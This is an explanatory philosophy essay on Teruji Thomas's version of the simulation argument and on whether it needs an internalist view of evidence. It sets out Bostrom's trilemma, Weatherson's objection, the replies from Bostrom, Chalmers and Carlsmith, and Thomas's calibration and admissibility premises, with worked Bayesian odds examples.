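# Teruji Thomas on whether the simulation argument needs an internalist view of evidence

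## The simulation argument and two views of evidence

The simulation argument, published by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, is about whether we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom had in mind simulations of whole worlds, including the people in them, who would be conscious and have experiences much like ours. This raises the question of whether simulated people would also have the same evidence as we do.

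If simulated and non-simulated people have the same evidence, and most people are simulated, it seems natural to think that we probably are too. But perhaps a person who sees a real dagger has evidence that a person looking at a simulated one lacks. In that case, some of us may already have evidence that we are not simulated, however many simulated people there are. In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson (2003) raised this objection to Bostrom.

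Teruji Thomas's working paper *Simulation Expectation* (Global Priorities Institute, Oxford, 2021) gives a new argument that each of us is much more likely to be simulated than not, and tentatively answers Weatherson's objection. The revised version (*Erkenntnis*, 2024) sketches three ways to meet the objection. One is to hold that a person's evidence is essentially how things appear to her.

Thomas calls a conscious person living in a computer simulation a *simulant person*, and one living at the ground level of reality a *non-simulant person*. His conclusion, *Sim*, is that my evidence makes it far more probable that I am simulant than non-simulant.

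### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: the human species is very likely to go extinct before reaching a technologically mature, "posthuman" stage; any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own evolutionary history; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. He did not himself argue for Sim.

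The reasoning starts from computing power. Bostrom estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second, and a posthuman civilisation might build a great many such computers. Bostrom (2025) explains in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that a simulation needs only enough detail to look real to the people inside it, so its makers can leave out things that are very small or very far away and fill them in when somebody looks.

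If simulations require so few resources, a few willing civilisations are enough for simulant people to outnumber non-simulant people. For example, if only one civilisation in a thousand ever simulates its own past, but does so a million times, with as many people in each simulation as in the original, there will be a thousand simulant people for every non-simulant person.

To get from that ratio to "we are almost certainly simulated", Bostrom needs a principle that links proportions to confidence. He calls it a bland indifference principle. In symbols close to Weatherson's:

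Cr(I am a simulant person | *f* = *x*) = *x*

Here Cr is a rational person's credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, and *f* is the fraction of people who are simulated. If there are a thousand simulated people for every non-simulated one, *x* is 1000/1001, and a person who knew this should be about 99.9 per cent confident that she is simulated. Bostrom defends this reasoning by arguing that if everyone, simulated or not, guessed that they belong to an early generation that lives before the simulations begin, almost all would be wrong.

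The principle applies only to someone who has no information that experiences like hers are more likely, or less likely, to occur inside a simulation than outside one. This condition concerns experiences, so it covers all her evidence only if that evidence includes nothing beyond her experiences. Bostrom's critics have challenged him on this point.

Bostrom defends only the three-way claim. On *The Simulation Argument*, the website where he collects the debate, he writes that we currently have no grounds for eliminating any of the three alternatives. In 2025 he still said only that the simulation hypothesis has a "substantial probability" and declined to name a number. Thomas reads the 2003 paper as leaving Bostrom with a credence of roughly one third in *High Ratio*, the claim that there are many simulant people for every non-simulant person. Somebody with that credence could be one-third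 confident that she is simulant, which is surprisingly high but far short of Sim.

The argument under dispute starts from the empirical premise that most people are simulated, called High Ratio, and concludes that I probably am too. Thomas calls it the classic argument and notes that Bostrom does not endorse it. If I knew nothing else about myself, High Ratio would make it extremely likely that I am simulated. I do know other things, but according to the argument none of them is strong evidence against my being simulated, so it remains extremely likely. Thomas replaces High Ratio with an expected ratio of simulated to non-simulated people. He keeps the step about the other things I know, which is the step that a theory of evidence can undermine.

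### Evidence, odds and the Bayes factor

Thomas works in a Bayesian framework, where evidence is always a proposition, something true or false that probabilities can be conditional on. The proposition that a gun had the suspect's fingerprints on it may be evidence in this sense, but the gun itself is not. A person's *total evidence* (E) is everything she has to go on, treated as one proposition about herself.

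A patient might know that exactly eighty of the hundred people in her group have type-A blood and still not know whether she is one of the eighty. She is missing a fact "about herself", namely which of those people she is. Philosophers call propositions of this kind self-locating. Thomas follows the philosopher David Lewis in putting every proposition into the form "I am F", where F is some property. "I am a simulant person" already has that form, and "Grass is green" becomes "I am in a world where grass is green".

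For two hypotheses, that I am F and that I am G, the *odds* are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

Odds(F/G | E) = Pr(I am F | E) ÷ Pr(I am G | E)

Pr measures how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, which can differ from how confident anyone is in it. Thomas prefers odds to plain probabilities partly because they simplify his formulas. Odds also compare only the hypotheses that I am a simulant and that I am a non-simulant, so they allow for the chance that I am neither in his sense. I might be a Boltzmann brain, a conscious brain formed by a random thermal fluctuation, which Thomas does not count as a person.

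When a person's evidence grows from E to some stronger E′, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*:

Bayes factor = Pr(E′ | I am F, and E) ÷ Pr(E′ | I am G, and E)

This factor is how many times more likely the new evidence is if I am F than if I am G. A factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a factor below 1 favours G.

Thomas illustrates this with blood types. I am one of 100 patients, of whom 80 have type-A blood and 20 have type B. If I know nothing more, the odds that I have type A are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Then I learn that my mother had type-B blood, and I learn nothing similar about the other patients. Because blood type is heritable, this is evidence that I have type B. Thomas gives no figures for its strength, but if one in ten type-A people and one in two type-B people have a type-B mother, the Bayes factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. My odds of having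 type A fall to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, a probability of about 0.44.

Counting the patients gives the same answer. We would expect about 8 of the 80 type-A patients and about 10 of the 20 type-B patients to have a type-B mother. Like those 18 people, I have a type-B mother, so the probability that I am type A is 8/18, or about 0.44. The ratio in the whole group is still 4 to 1, but those are no longer the right odds for me. If I had instead learned my street address, which is presumably as likely for one blood type as for the other, the factor would have been 1 and my odds of being type A would have stayed at 4 to 1.

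The size of the ratio matters as well. If type-A patients outnumbered type-B patients by a thousand to one, the same news about my mother would cut the odds that I am type A only from 1000 to 200. Weak evidence makes little difference when the ratio is that large. But evidence that no type-A patient could have has a Bayes factor of zero, so it reduces the odds to zero whatever the ratio. It therefore matters a good deal whether a non-simulant person can have evidence that simulant people hardly ever have, or cannot have at all.

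### Seeing a dagger and hallucinating one

Suppose one person sees a dagger and another hallucinates one so vividly that she cannot tell the difference. On an *internalist view of evidence*, as Thomas uses the term, they have the same evidence, because evidence is essentially how things appear and to both of them there appears to be a dagger. On an *externalist view of evidence*, a person's evidence can include facts about the world. The person who sees the dagger may have as evidence that there is a dagger in front of her, while the person hallucinating has at best the evidence that there seems to be one. Weatherson uses this pair to introduce a third case, a person in a simulation who looks at a simulated dagger.

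Silins (2005), in *Deception and Evidence*, defines the contrast precisely using the idea of "internal twins". Two people are internal twins if they share all the mental states that a person can be in even if what those states represent is false, such as beliefs, apparent perceptions and apparent memories. Seeing and knowing do not count, because nobody can see or know that something is so when it isn't. Internalists hold that internal twins necessarily have the same evidence, and externalists deny this. This definition leaves open which facts count as evidence for an externalist, who might include everything a person perceives, or everything she believes both truly and with justification.

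The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows, and nothing else. He proposed this view, *evidence as knowledge*, in 1997 and defended it again in his 2000 book *Knowledge and its Limits*. In *E = K, but what about R?*, he argues for it from the roles evidence has to play. Evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, good hypotheses explain it, and the probability of a hypothesis is conditional on it. Only propositions can play these roles, and they need to be true, since a false piece of evidence would rule out some true hypotheses. Truth is not enough, because there are many truths a given person has no access to, and knowledge is the obvious form of access.

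Williamson sees no reason to limit evidence to what a person knows by perception or introspection. The evidence that the Holocaust happened consists of all sorts of publicly available historical facts. Williamson objects to accounts that limit evidence to a person's own inner states because, on those accounts, the beliefs of a consistent and blinkered enough Holocaust denier may fit his evidence very well. True evidence can still mislead on Williamson's view. When somebody skilfully frames an innocent woman, her guilt may be highly probable given where the fingerprints really were and what the witnesses really said.

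If evidence is knowledge, people do not always know what their evidence is, because they do not always know whether they know something. Williamson's example is a zoo visitor who sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. The visitor wrongly believes both that he saw a zebra and that he knows he did. His evidence therefore does not include the proposition that he saw a zebra, and he is in no position to find this out. Weatherson applies the point to simulations, arguing that a simulated person could have different evidence from someone who sees a real dagger and be unable to know it, even if neither would notice a difference.

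This may well seem a defect in the view, because people want evidence to guide them, and it is hard to be guided by evidence one cannot identify. Williamson replies that internalists have the same problem, since inner life is fleeting and obscure. He generally finds it easier to say what is going on around him than what is going on in his own mind. The reply is fair, but an internalist can answer that the visitor to the zoo is still better placed to say how the animal looks than what it is.

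Internalists have sometimes argued from the opposite assumption, that a reflective person can always work out what her evidence is. If a deceived person's evidence differed from that of someone who sees a real dagger, she could notice the difference and conclude that she is deceived. Since nobody can do that, they conclude that the evidence must be the same in both cases. This argument fails if Williamson is right about the painted mule. Silins, who has some sympathy for externalism, thinks internalists have a better argument that makes no assumption about what people can know of their evidence.

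The case for the internalist view starts from a thought experiment in which a careful thinker has a counterpart in another world. A demon gives the counterpart exactly the same experiences, but nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. Thomas Kelly reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) that many philosophers hold the counterpart's beliefs to be just as well justified. If they are, and evidence is what justifies belief, it is natural to conclude that the two thinkers have the same evidence. Bostrom separates his own argument from sceptical stories like this one, because he starts from the world as we take it to be and looks for empirical reasons to revise that picture. Still, a simulant person whose world misleads her is in much the same position as the demon's victim, and anyone who accepts the judgement about the victim will probably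 accept it about her.

Williamson agrees that there is something right about the victim's beliefs, but he attributes this to her good habits rather than to her evidence, which is poor. She forms beliefs in the way that ordinarily gives people knowledge, but she is unlucky enough to be in circumstances where it fails.

Silins raises a less expected problem for externalism. Gary correctly remembers that he had a banana with breakfast yesterday, but he is only 0.9 confident because his memory is a little unreliable. If he still knows that he had the banana, and evidence is what one knows, then the probability on his evidence is 1, and he should be more confident than he is. Barry, his radically deceived twin, is also 0.9 confident. Barry's evidence is only that he *seems* to remember a banana, which might make it 0.9 probable that he had one, so his confidence would be exactly right. Barry would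 then be better justified than Gary, even though he is deceived and Gary is not. An externalist can reply that Gary has more evidence than he uses, but this implies that a great many ordinary, cautious beliefs are too cautious.

Equal justification may not imply equal evidence. Kelly concludes in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) that even radically different things can play the justifying role of evidence. If he is right, two people might be equally justified in believing that there is a dagger in front of them, even though one's evidence is the sight of a dagger and the other's is the mere appearance of one.

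## Weatherson's objection and the replies to it

Weatherson shares many of Bostrom's expectations about the future but denies that they give us good reason to think we are simulant ourselves. *Are You a Sim?* opens with The Sims, a computer game in which players run neighbourhoods of simple simulated characters. Weatherson supposes for the sake of argument that such characters will one day be conscious. He thinks it unlikely that humanity will die out, run into an unexpected limit on computing power or lose interest in simulating people, so he expects simulant people to far outnumber non-simulant people.

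### The argument Weatherson attacks

Weatherson looks for a general principle that could support Bostrom's indifference principle, and tests several candidates on "Rat", an imaginary person who is much like us but perfectly rational. Rat's confidence that she has a property should not always match the fraction of people who have it. For example, she may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that she does.

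One of Weatherson's objections is that Rat would contradict herself if she matched her confidence to the proportions for every property she is unsure about. Weatherson shows this with the artificial property of being a "suman", which is either a non-simulant person who has had some experience unique to Rat or a simulant person who has not. The problem would arise even if evidence consisted only of experiences, so it is separate from the objection about evidence.

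The most promising version, Weatherson thinks, applies the principle to Rat's confidence before she has any evidence about herself, and then adds a claim about her evidence:

P1. Before Rat has any evidence, her confidence that she is simulant, given that a fraction *x* of people are simulant, is *x*.

P2. All of Rat's evidence is probabilistically independent of whether she is simulant.

C. Rat's present confidence that she is simulant, given that a fraction *x* of people are simulant, is still *x*.

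Weatherson finds P1 reasonable enough but attacks P2, which amounts to saying that Rat's evidence has a Bayes factor of 1. He gives three reasons. First, pieces of evidence can be irrelevant separately but relevant together. If you toss two coins, you can't tell from either result alone whether they match, but you can from both. Second, nobody has shown that P2 is true. Having no reason to think that Rat's evidence is more likely on one hypothesis is different from having a reason to think that it is equally likely on both. Third, Rat's evidence may include more than her conscious experiences, and most of the replies address this point.

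### Evidence that simulant people lack

Weatherson gives two versions of this last point. In the externalist version, the dagger case, the objects Rat perceives are part of her evidence, and a simulated person does not perceive them.

The other version comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that our evidence is the irritation of our sense organs. If Rat's evidence includes the fact that light is irritating her eyes in a certain way, then she has eyes. A simulant person may have simulated eyes, but Weatherson says these are not eyes, so the simulant cannot have Rat's evidence.

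Weatherson calls the Quinean version internalist, presumably because it locates evidence no further out than the surface of the body. On Thomas's definition it would count as externalist, since an irritated retina is a fact about the world, not about how things appear. The label matters little, because on both versions two people can have the same conscious experiences but different evidence. Weatherson says Bostrom needs an argument that this is impossible and doesn't clearly have one. He allows that a good argument may exist.

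Suppose there are 1,000 simulant people for every non-simulant person, and Rat knows this. By P1, her odds of being simulant start at 1,000 to 1. If simulant people are just as likely as non-simulant people to have her evidence, the Bayes factor is 1 and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1. If no simulant person can have it, the factor is 0 and so are the odds. The odds can be low even if some simulant people have the evidence. If every non-simulant person had it and one simulant person in a million did, Rat's odds of being simulant would be 1,000 × 0.000001, or 1 to 1,000.

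A simulant person who knew the same ratio would have only the evidence that there seems to be a dagger. Non-simulant people have that evidence too, so her odds of being simulant would stay at 1,000 to 1. She and Rat would describe their situations in identical words, but she ought to be almost sure that she is simulant, while Rat may be sure of not being simulant.

Weatherson's own conclusion is more modest than this arithmetic suggests. He says that Rat may, not that she should, be confident that she is human (his word for non-simulant), even while knowing that most people like her are simulant. His reason is that it is plausibly permissible to give a hypothesis high credence when there is no good reason not to. But nobody has evidence against the claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd, and it would be strange to be confident of it. Weatherson could answer that the symmetry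 between odd and even is a good reason not to be confident, but Bostrom's defenders will then say that a majority of 1,000 to 1 is also a good reason.

### Two martinis and four

Weatherson returned to the subject in *Philosophy in the Newspapers* (2004), a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, after a newspaper article discussed Bostrom's argument without mentioning Weatherson's reply to it. In the post, he disputes the tempting argument that I cannot tell that I am not simulated, because if I were simulated I could not tell that I was.

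He argues that this doesn't follow, because "cannot be told apart from" is not a symmetric relation. He can safely walk down steep steps after two martinis but not after four. After four, he also can't tell his abilities apart from those he had after two. But after two he may still be able to tell that the steps are safe for him, because his judgement is better then. In the same way, a person who really sees the world may be able to tell that she does, even though a simulant person would fail to notice that she doesn't.

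Several readers objected. Thomas Dent asked why people in a simulation should have lesser capacities. Matt, who had been short-sighted until the age of about eleven without realising it, wondered how Weatherson could know that there was no better-sighted world one level up. Daniel Elstein rejected the martini case, arguing that if you can't tell that you are drunk when you are, you can't tell that you are sober when you are either. Monica thought that Weatherson was assuming he was material in order to show that he was.

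In his replies, Weatherson agrees that the assumption would beg the question against a sceptic, but he isn't arguing with one. Bostrom claims that ordinary beliefs about the world lead to doubts about whether we are material beings, so Weatherson thinks he may rely on those beliefs, including the belief that he is material, until somebody shows that they are false. This seems fair, since Bostrom himself starts from the world as we take it to be. Weatherson answers the question about capacities by saying that we can see tables, chairs and beer mugs and simulated people cannot. He answers Elstein with a simpler example of asymmetry, which is that he can tell he is not a rock, although a rock can't tell anything.

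The rock example shows that the relation is not symmetric, but Bostrom does not need the tempting line of thought, because he relies on the ratio. Suppose the martini drinker knows that, of every thousand guests who feel sure they have had only two martinis, 999 have had four. Even if he has had only two and his judgement is sound, he would be unwise to trust it on the steps.

### Bostrom's reply

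Bostrom replied in the same journal in 2005, in *The Simulation Argument*. His argument can rely on a weaker version of P2, that none of our evidence bears *strongly* on whether we are simulant. For example, simulators may prefer to simulate interesting lives, in which case a dull life is some evidence of not being simulant. Bostrom calls such considerations "at best weak and speculative". Even if a dull life were ten times more likely for a non-simulant person, odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of being simulant would fall only to 100 to 1.

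This weaker premise still conflicts with Weatherson's view that seeing a dagger is as strong as evidence can be. Bostrom argues that externalism doesn't help in a world where "illusions are ubiquitous". For example, in an ordinary room, an externalist can say that seeing a person in front of you gives you the evidence that she is there. But in a hall of mirrors, where you know that most of the people you seem to see are reflections, you can't take what you see at face value, even if this person is real. Similarly, on Bostrom's view, if we know that most people are simulant, we can't simply trust how the world appears to us.

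He has another argument, which he used briefly in 2003 and repeated in an email exchange that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) published on his blog. If we knew that everyone with observations like ours was simulant, we could deduce that we were. If the fraction of such people who were simulant rose through 90, 98, 99 and 99.9 per cent towards one, our confidence that we were simulant should surely approach certainty gradually too.

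Schwitzgebel objected that as long as at least one person is non-simulant, her grounds for thinking that she is non-simulant may differ from everyone else's. Ten thousand deluded people may have believed they were Napoleon, but Napoleon did not have to lower his confidence to one in ten thousand. Bostrom answered that it would be odd to be certain of being simulant if everyone is, but to give the idea no credence if there is a single exception.

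An externalist has a good reply to this, at least if she thinks evidence is what one knows. Nobody can know something false. If Rat really sees the world, it is false that everyone is simulant, so she can't know it and deduce from it that she is simulant. Only a simulant person could do that. As the fraction of people who are simulant rises, a simulant person's confidence that she is simulant should rise smoothly to 1, whereas Rat's can stay at zero for every fraction below 100 per cent. Rat's confidence never has to jump, because she can't be in a case where the fraction is 100 per cent.

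The reply avoids the jump but still faces a difficulty. Although Rat can't know that everyone is simulant, a source she has every reason to trust might mistakenly tell her so. It would be strange for her to dismiss this testimony because she can see her desk. If it ought to shake her confidence, testimony that 99.9 per cent of people are simulant presumably ought to as well.

Bostrom's other example in the exchange is harder for the externalist to answer, because it concerns a single person who can know all the relevant facts. Somebody moves her in and out of a simulation on alternating days, and she never notices the transfer. If she gives no credence to being in the simulation, she should be happy to bet every day that she is outside it, staking $1,000 to win $1. She will then lose $999 every two days.

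Jeremy, a commenter on the blog, gave what he called the boilerplate externalist answer. Externalists give different advice to people with different evidence, so Napoleon should bet that he is Napoleon and the deluded should not. If everyone followed this advice, most would not go broke. Schwitzgebel agreed. The answer is consistent, but the person in Bostrom's example would have to bet on some days and not on others without being able to tell the days apart. Whether that counts against externalism depends on whether people must be able to use their evidence to guide what they do, which Williamson denies.

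### Cats, zebras and tables

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that externalists can and should agree with Bostrom about the odds. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), he answers Weatherson by name in a passage reprinted from the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, which accompany his 2022 book on virtual worlds. He imagines that a reliable authority tells him that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just unknowingly taken a drug that makes them hallucinate normal-looking surroundings. He seems to see a cat. In fact he has not taken the drug, and the cat is real. An externalist might say that the cat is part of his evidence and that he should be very confident it is there. Chalmers thinks this is clearly wrong and that he should be 50 per cent confident.

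He then moves step by step towards simulations. If nine in ten apparent zebras in zoos are holograms, a visitor who knows this should be 90 per cent confident that she is looking at a hologram, even when the zebra is real. The same holds if all the apparent zebras are holograms in nine countries out of ten, and the visitor has no sign that her own country is special. And if all the apparent tables are simulated in nine worlds out of ten, anyone who knows this should be 90 per cent confident that her table is simulated and that she is too.

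Chalmers says externalists can accept these verdicts because most of them already allow other evidence to defeat the evidence of the senses. He mentions one exception, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who holds that a person can still know something despite such counter-evidence, although it would be unreasonable to keep believing it.

At one point Chalmers describes the simulation case as one in which 90 per cent of beings with *evidence* like ours are simulant. Weatherson grants only that most beings with *experiences* like ours are. The examples still work without this slip, since the people who took the drug don't have the evidence of a real cat either. They seem to me the most persuasive part of the case against Weatherson, because it is hard to believe that the lucky half may ignore what the authority told them. They do require people to *know*, or at least have good reason to believe, that most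 people are simulant. This assumption is fair against Weatherson, who expects such a majority himself.

### Whether simulant people have hands

Chalmers also has a more radical answer, that simulant people really do see tables and have hands. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), he argues that if we have always lived in a detailed simulation, we should conclude that tables exist and, like everything else in our physical world, are made of bits, in roughly the way that physics taught us they are made of particles. This discovery would change our view of what tables fundamentally are, but most of our everyday beliefs would remain true.

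Thomas concedes that if we are not in a simulation, the virtual hands of people who are in one are not hands, because our word "hand" refers to the things at the ends of our own arms. A simulant person's word "hand" refers to virtual hands, so she is right to say that she has two. This concession seems to help Weatherson, who might insist that a non-simulant person has evidence that no simulant person shares, namely that she has hands.

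But a Bayes factor depends on how likely the evidence is *if I am simulant*, and if I am, my hands are made of bits and are still hands. Similarly, if chemists found that the liquid in our lakes and rivers had never been H₂O, we would say that water is something else, not that the lakes contain no water. The presence of water in the lakes is therefore no evidence for one theory of its chemistry over another. In the same way, I am equally likely to have hands whether or not I am simulant, so the fact that I have them doesn't change the odds. This also deals with Quine's irritated eyes. Weatherson could reply that evidence is the fact itself, whatever words people use for it, and that no simulant person can share the fact about Rat's hands.

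Hanley (2016), in *Skepticism revisited*, accepts that virtual objects exist but doubts that this saves as many beliefs as Chalmers thinks. Some words apply to things because of what they do, whatever they are made of. Chalmers says this about "friend", and Hanley argues that "city" and "desert" may well be similar. If so, a brain in a vat in Tucson, fed experiences of living somewhere green and rural, seems to be wrong when it believes that it is not in a desert city. Chalmers can answer, as he does to a similar objection, that the brain's location is not the person's. Even if Hanley is right, this does little to help Weatherson, because few simulations are likely to run in desert cities. A simulant person is therefore almost as likely as anybody else to be outside a desert city.

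The size of the simulation matters more. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, restates his view for a "perfect" simulation of a whole universe, in which most of our beliefs would be true. Schwitzgebel had objected that a simulation might contain a single city, with fake news from everywhere else. Chalmers doubts that this would be easy to do, since the city's residents travel, make calls and remember their trips and calls in detail. He also expects most simulant people to live in large simulations. Even if there were a million one-person simulations for every large one with billions of people, the large ones would hold over a thousand times as many people. He still allows at least a one-in-ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

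If only one in ten simulated people lived in a simulation that left out the rest of the Earth, knowing that the rest of the Earth exists would do little to help Weatherson. It would reduce the odds of being simulated only from 1,000 to 1 to 900 to 1. Knowing facts about distant galaxies could help more, because a simulation could contain the whole Earth and all its people but leave out nearly everything beyond, and most simulations might do so to save computing power. Thomas therefore states the objection in terms of the universe at large instead of hands and eyeballs.

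## Thomas's argument from the expected ratio of simulated people

Thomas also raises a separate objection to the classic argument, which is that we have little evidence for its main premise, High Ratio. High Ratio is partly a claim about how many people live at the ground level of reality. If I am a simulant person, I have no experience of the ground level, and it need not resemble my world. Suppose I learned that the people in my world create simulant people who far outnumber them. This would straightforwardly support High Ratio only if my world is the ground level, which the classic argument gives me reason to doubt.

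In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) accuses Bostrom of "selective scepticism" for trusting our evidence about the physical limits of computers but not our evidence that we have real human hands. If we are simulated, our simulators could have misled us about the limits of computers too.

### From High Ratio to High Expectation

Thomas replaces High Ratio with *High Expectation*, the claim that the *reference class* (R) has a high expected ratio of simulant to non-simulant people, on the supposition that I am non-simulant myself. Writing Exp for an expected value, he defines this ratio as follows:

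Exp(ratio in R | E, and I am non-simulant) = the sum, over every possible ratio *r*, of *r* × Pr(ratio in R is *r* | E, and I am non-simulant)

High Expectation differs from High Ratio in three ways. First, it is conditional on my being non-simulant. If I am non-simulant, the computers and people around me belong to the ground level, so what I know about them is evidence about the ground level. Second, it concerns an expected ratio, which can be high even if the actual ratio is almost certainly zero. If there is a 1 per cent chance that our descendants will create a million simulant people for each of us, and otherwise they will create none, the expected ratio is 10,000. Third, it counts only people in R, who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.

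Thomas does not argue for High Expectation in detail, but he thinks that Bostrom's estimates of computing power support it better than High Ratio. Our descendants may well never simulate the 21st century, but they might be able to do so an enormous number of times using almost none of their resources, so even a small chance that they will could make the expected ratio high. He assumes that R has finitely many members, because reasoning from frequencies raises serious problems when populations are infinite.

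### From the expected ratio to the odds

The next premise, *Calibration*, links ratios to odds:

Odds(simulant/non-simulant | I am in R, and the ratio in R is *r*) = *r*

This is why one of the 100 patients had 4 to 1 odds of having type-A blood before she learned her mother's blood type. The idea is that, within any one world, I am equally likely, given my evidence, to be each of the people I might be. Thomas does not claim this works for every property. Even if I knew only that I was one of eight billion people, I could still be certain that I was me.

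Calibration applies to people who know the ratio, and Thomas extends it to people who don't. In one example, all I know is that I am in R. If I am non-simulant, there is a 0.9 probability that R contains no simulant people and a 0.1 probability that it contains 100 for every non-simulant person. The expected ratio is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

We can find the odds by assigning one unit of probability to my being a non-simulant person in a world with simulations. My being a non-simulant person in a world without them is nine times as likely, so it has nine units. By Calibration, my being a simulant person in a world with simulations is 100 times as likely as my being a non-simulant person there, so it has 100 units. The odds that I am simulant rather than non-simulant are therefore 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, the same as the expected ratio.

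The general proof follows the same steps. For each possible ratio *r*, Calibration implies:

Pr(I am simulant, and the ratio is *r* | R) = *r* × Pr(I am non-simulant, and the ratio is *r* | R)

Adding up the right-hand side over every *r* gives Pr(I am non-simulant | R) multiplied by the expected ratio if I am non-simulant. The left-hand side adds up to at most Pr(I am simulant | R). It may add up to less, because I could also be a simulant person in a world where R has no non-simulant members, so that there is no finite ratio. Dividing both sides by Pr(I am non-simulant | R) gives the result that Thomas calls Calibration*:

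Odds(simulant/non-simulant | R) ≥ Exp(ratio in R | R, and I am non-simulant)

### What the condition does

In this example, 0.1 is the probability of simulations *if I am non-simulant*. Suppose instead that 0.1 is my credence in simulations before I suppose anything about which kind of person I am. I then give 0.9 to there being no simulations, in which case I am non-simulant. I divide the other 0.1 between being simulant and being non-simulant in the proportion 100 to 1. The results are very different:

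| | 0.1 is the probability if I am non-simulant | 0.1 is my credence before supposing so |
|---|---|---|
| No simulations; I am non-simulant | 0.082 | 0.900 |
| Simulations; I am non-simulant | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Simulations; I am simulant | 0.909 | 0.099 |
| Odds that I am simulant | 10 | about 0.11 |

Larger simulations would widen the gap. With a million simulant people for every non-simulant person, the odds in the first column would be 100,000 to 1, but those in the second would still be about 0.11.

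Calibration* holds in both columns. In the second, the probability that there are simulations, given that I am non-simulant, is only about 0.001. This makes the expected ratio about 0.11, so High Expectation is false. We cannot tell from the mathematics which column describes us.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that Thomas applies the lesson of the classic argument and then forgets it. The lesson is that I can't be confident both that there are vast numbers of simulant people and that I am not one of them. Suppose someone has always assumed that she is non-simulant, and gives 1 per cent credence to humanity creating vast numbers of simulant people. She then learns that this 1 per cent must be tiny compared with her credence that she is simulant herself.

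She could shrink the 1 per cent and the 99 per cent in proportion until she is almost certain of being simulant, which is in effect what Thomas does. But Carlsmith says nothing requires her to keep the proportion, and he finds it much more attractive to cut the 1 per cent to almost nothing and leave the 99 per cent alone. She would then no longer have ordinary expectations about the future, even on the supposition that she is non-simulant. Carlsmith accepts that if she did keep those expectations, she would have to conclude that she is simulant.

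He illustrates the point with a world in which simulations look almost impossible, the government has permanently banned them, and an approaching asteroid will almost certainly kill everyone. Forecasters there might still allow a tiny chance of an unimaginably large number of simulations. If that number were large enough, the expected ratio would be high, and everyone should conclude that they are simulated. Carlsmith doubts that the people trying to stop the asteroid could then relax.

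Thomas could answer that the proportion of 1 to 99 reflects what the woman knows about computers, governments and asteroids. If she is at the ground level, this knowledge bears on what her descendants will do. If an infallible voice told her that she is non-simulant, she would naturally go back to her 1 per cent. If she had followed Carlsmith, she would instead be practically certain that humanity will never create simulations, although the voice had told her nothing about anyone's plans or machines. She would also have to grow more certain of this as computers improved. Whenever she learned that simulations could hold ten times as many people, she would have to consider them ten times less likely, given that she is non-simulant, to keep her odds of being simulant at about 1 to 99.

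But Thomas's reasoning has a strange result too. In his example, the probability of simulations is 10 per cent if I am non-simulant, but about 92 per cent once I allow that I may be simulant. Carlsmith admits that his alternative is presumptuous, though he thinks it is less so than being certain of simulation in the world with the asteroid. He has a point about that world, because the whole expected ratio there comes from a tiny probability that nobody could estimate reliably. When the chance of simulations is about one in ten, Thomas's answer seems better, because it is hard to see why the size of a simulation should make it so much less likely that anybody builds it. Still, High Expectation is less purely empirical than Thomas suggests, since it depends on which of our expectations we keep when we suppose that we are non-simulant.

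### Admissibility

Calibration* is about a person who knows only that she is in R. Since everyone knows more than that, Thomas adds a last premise, *Admissibility*. It says that the rest of her evidence changes neither her odds of being simulant nor the expected ratio:

Odds(simulant/non-simulant | E) = Odds(simulant/non-simulant | R)

Exp(ratio in R | E, and I am non-simulant) = Exp(ratio in R | R, and I am non-simulant)

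With these two equations, he can replace R with the person's total evidence (E) on both sides of Calibration*:

Odds(simulant/non-simulant | E) ≥ Exp(ratio in R | E, and I am non-simulant)

High Expectation says that the right-hand side is high. The odds on the left must therefore be high too, which is Sim.

The two equations need to hold only roughly, and in the 2021 version Thomas works out how much error is allowable. Let *a* be the Bayes factor of my evidence beyond being in R, and let *b* be the factor by which that evidence multiplies the expected ratio. The odds that I am simulant are then at least *a*/*b* times the expected ratio. If the expected ratio is a million, *a* is 1/100 and *b* is 2, the odds are still at least 5,000 to 1. But if *a* is zero, the argument gives no support to Sim.

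Thomas can choose R as he likes, since Sim does not mention it, but one of his premises is easier to defend if R is detailed and another if R is broad. If R included everything I know about myself, Admissibility would be trivially true, but hardly any simulant person would share all those details, so the expected ratio would be low. If R applied to nearly everyone who has ever lived, a high ratio would be easier to defend, but it would be hard to tell whether the rest of my evidence mattered. Thomas aims for an R between these extremes, which includes the apparent course of civilisation but leaves out my name and address.

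Carlsmith asks why we should keep some of our beliefs and drop others when we define such a class. Suppose we know that our descendants will simulate only squid-people. The ratio would then be high only if R were very broad, such as everyone who seems to live early in their civilisation's history. He says that class would be admissible only if we left out of our evidence the fact that all the simulated people are squid-people, but kept the belief that there will be many of them. He sees the same problem in simulations of human history, since probably none of them will contain the exact set of books on his shelves.

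Thomas could reply that he doesn't drop any beliefs. R only settles which people to count, and the odds in his conclusion are conditional on everything I know, including what I know about my books. Admissibility requires only that a simulant person in R be about as likely as a non-simulant one to own those books. Perhaps no simulation contains Carlsmith's exact shelf, but his non-simulant neighbours don't have it either. The squid case is harder, because nobody knows whether, in so broad a class, human bodies are as common among simulant people as among non-simulant ones. Thomas can say that Admissibility is doubtful there, so his argument supports no conclusion. Carlsmith would not be satisfied, because he thinks both cases call for the same verdict.

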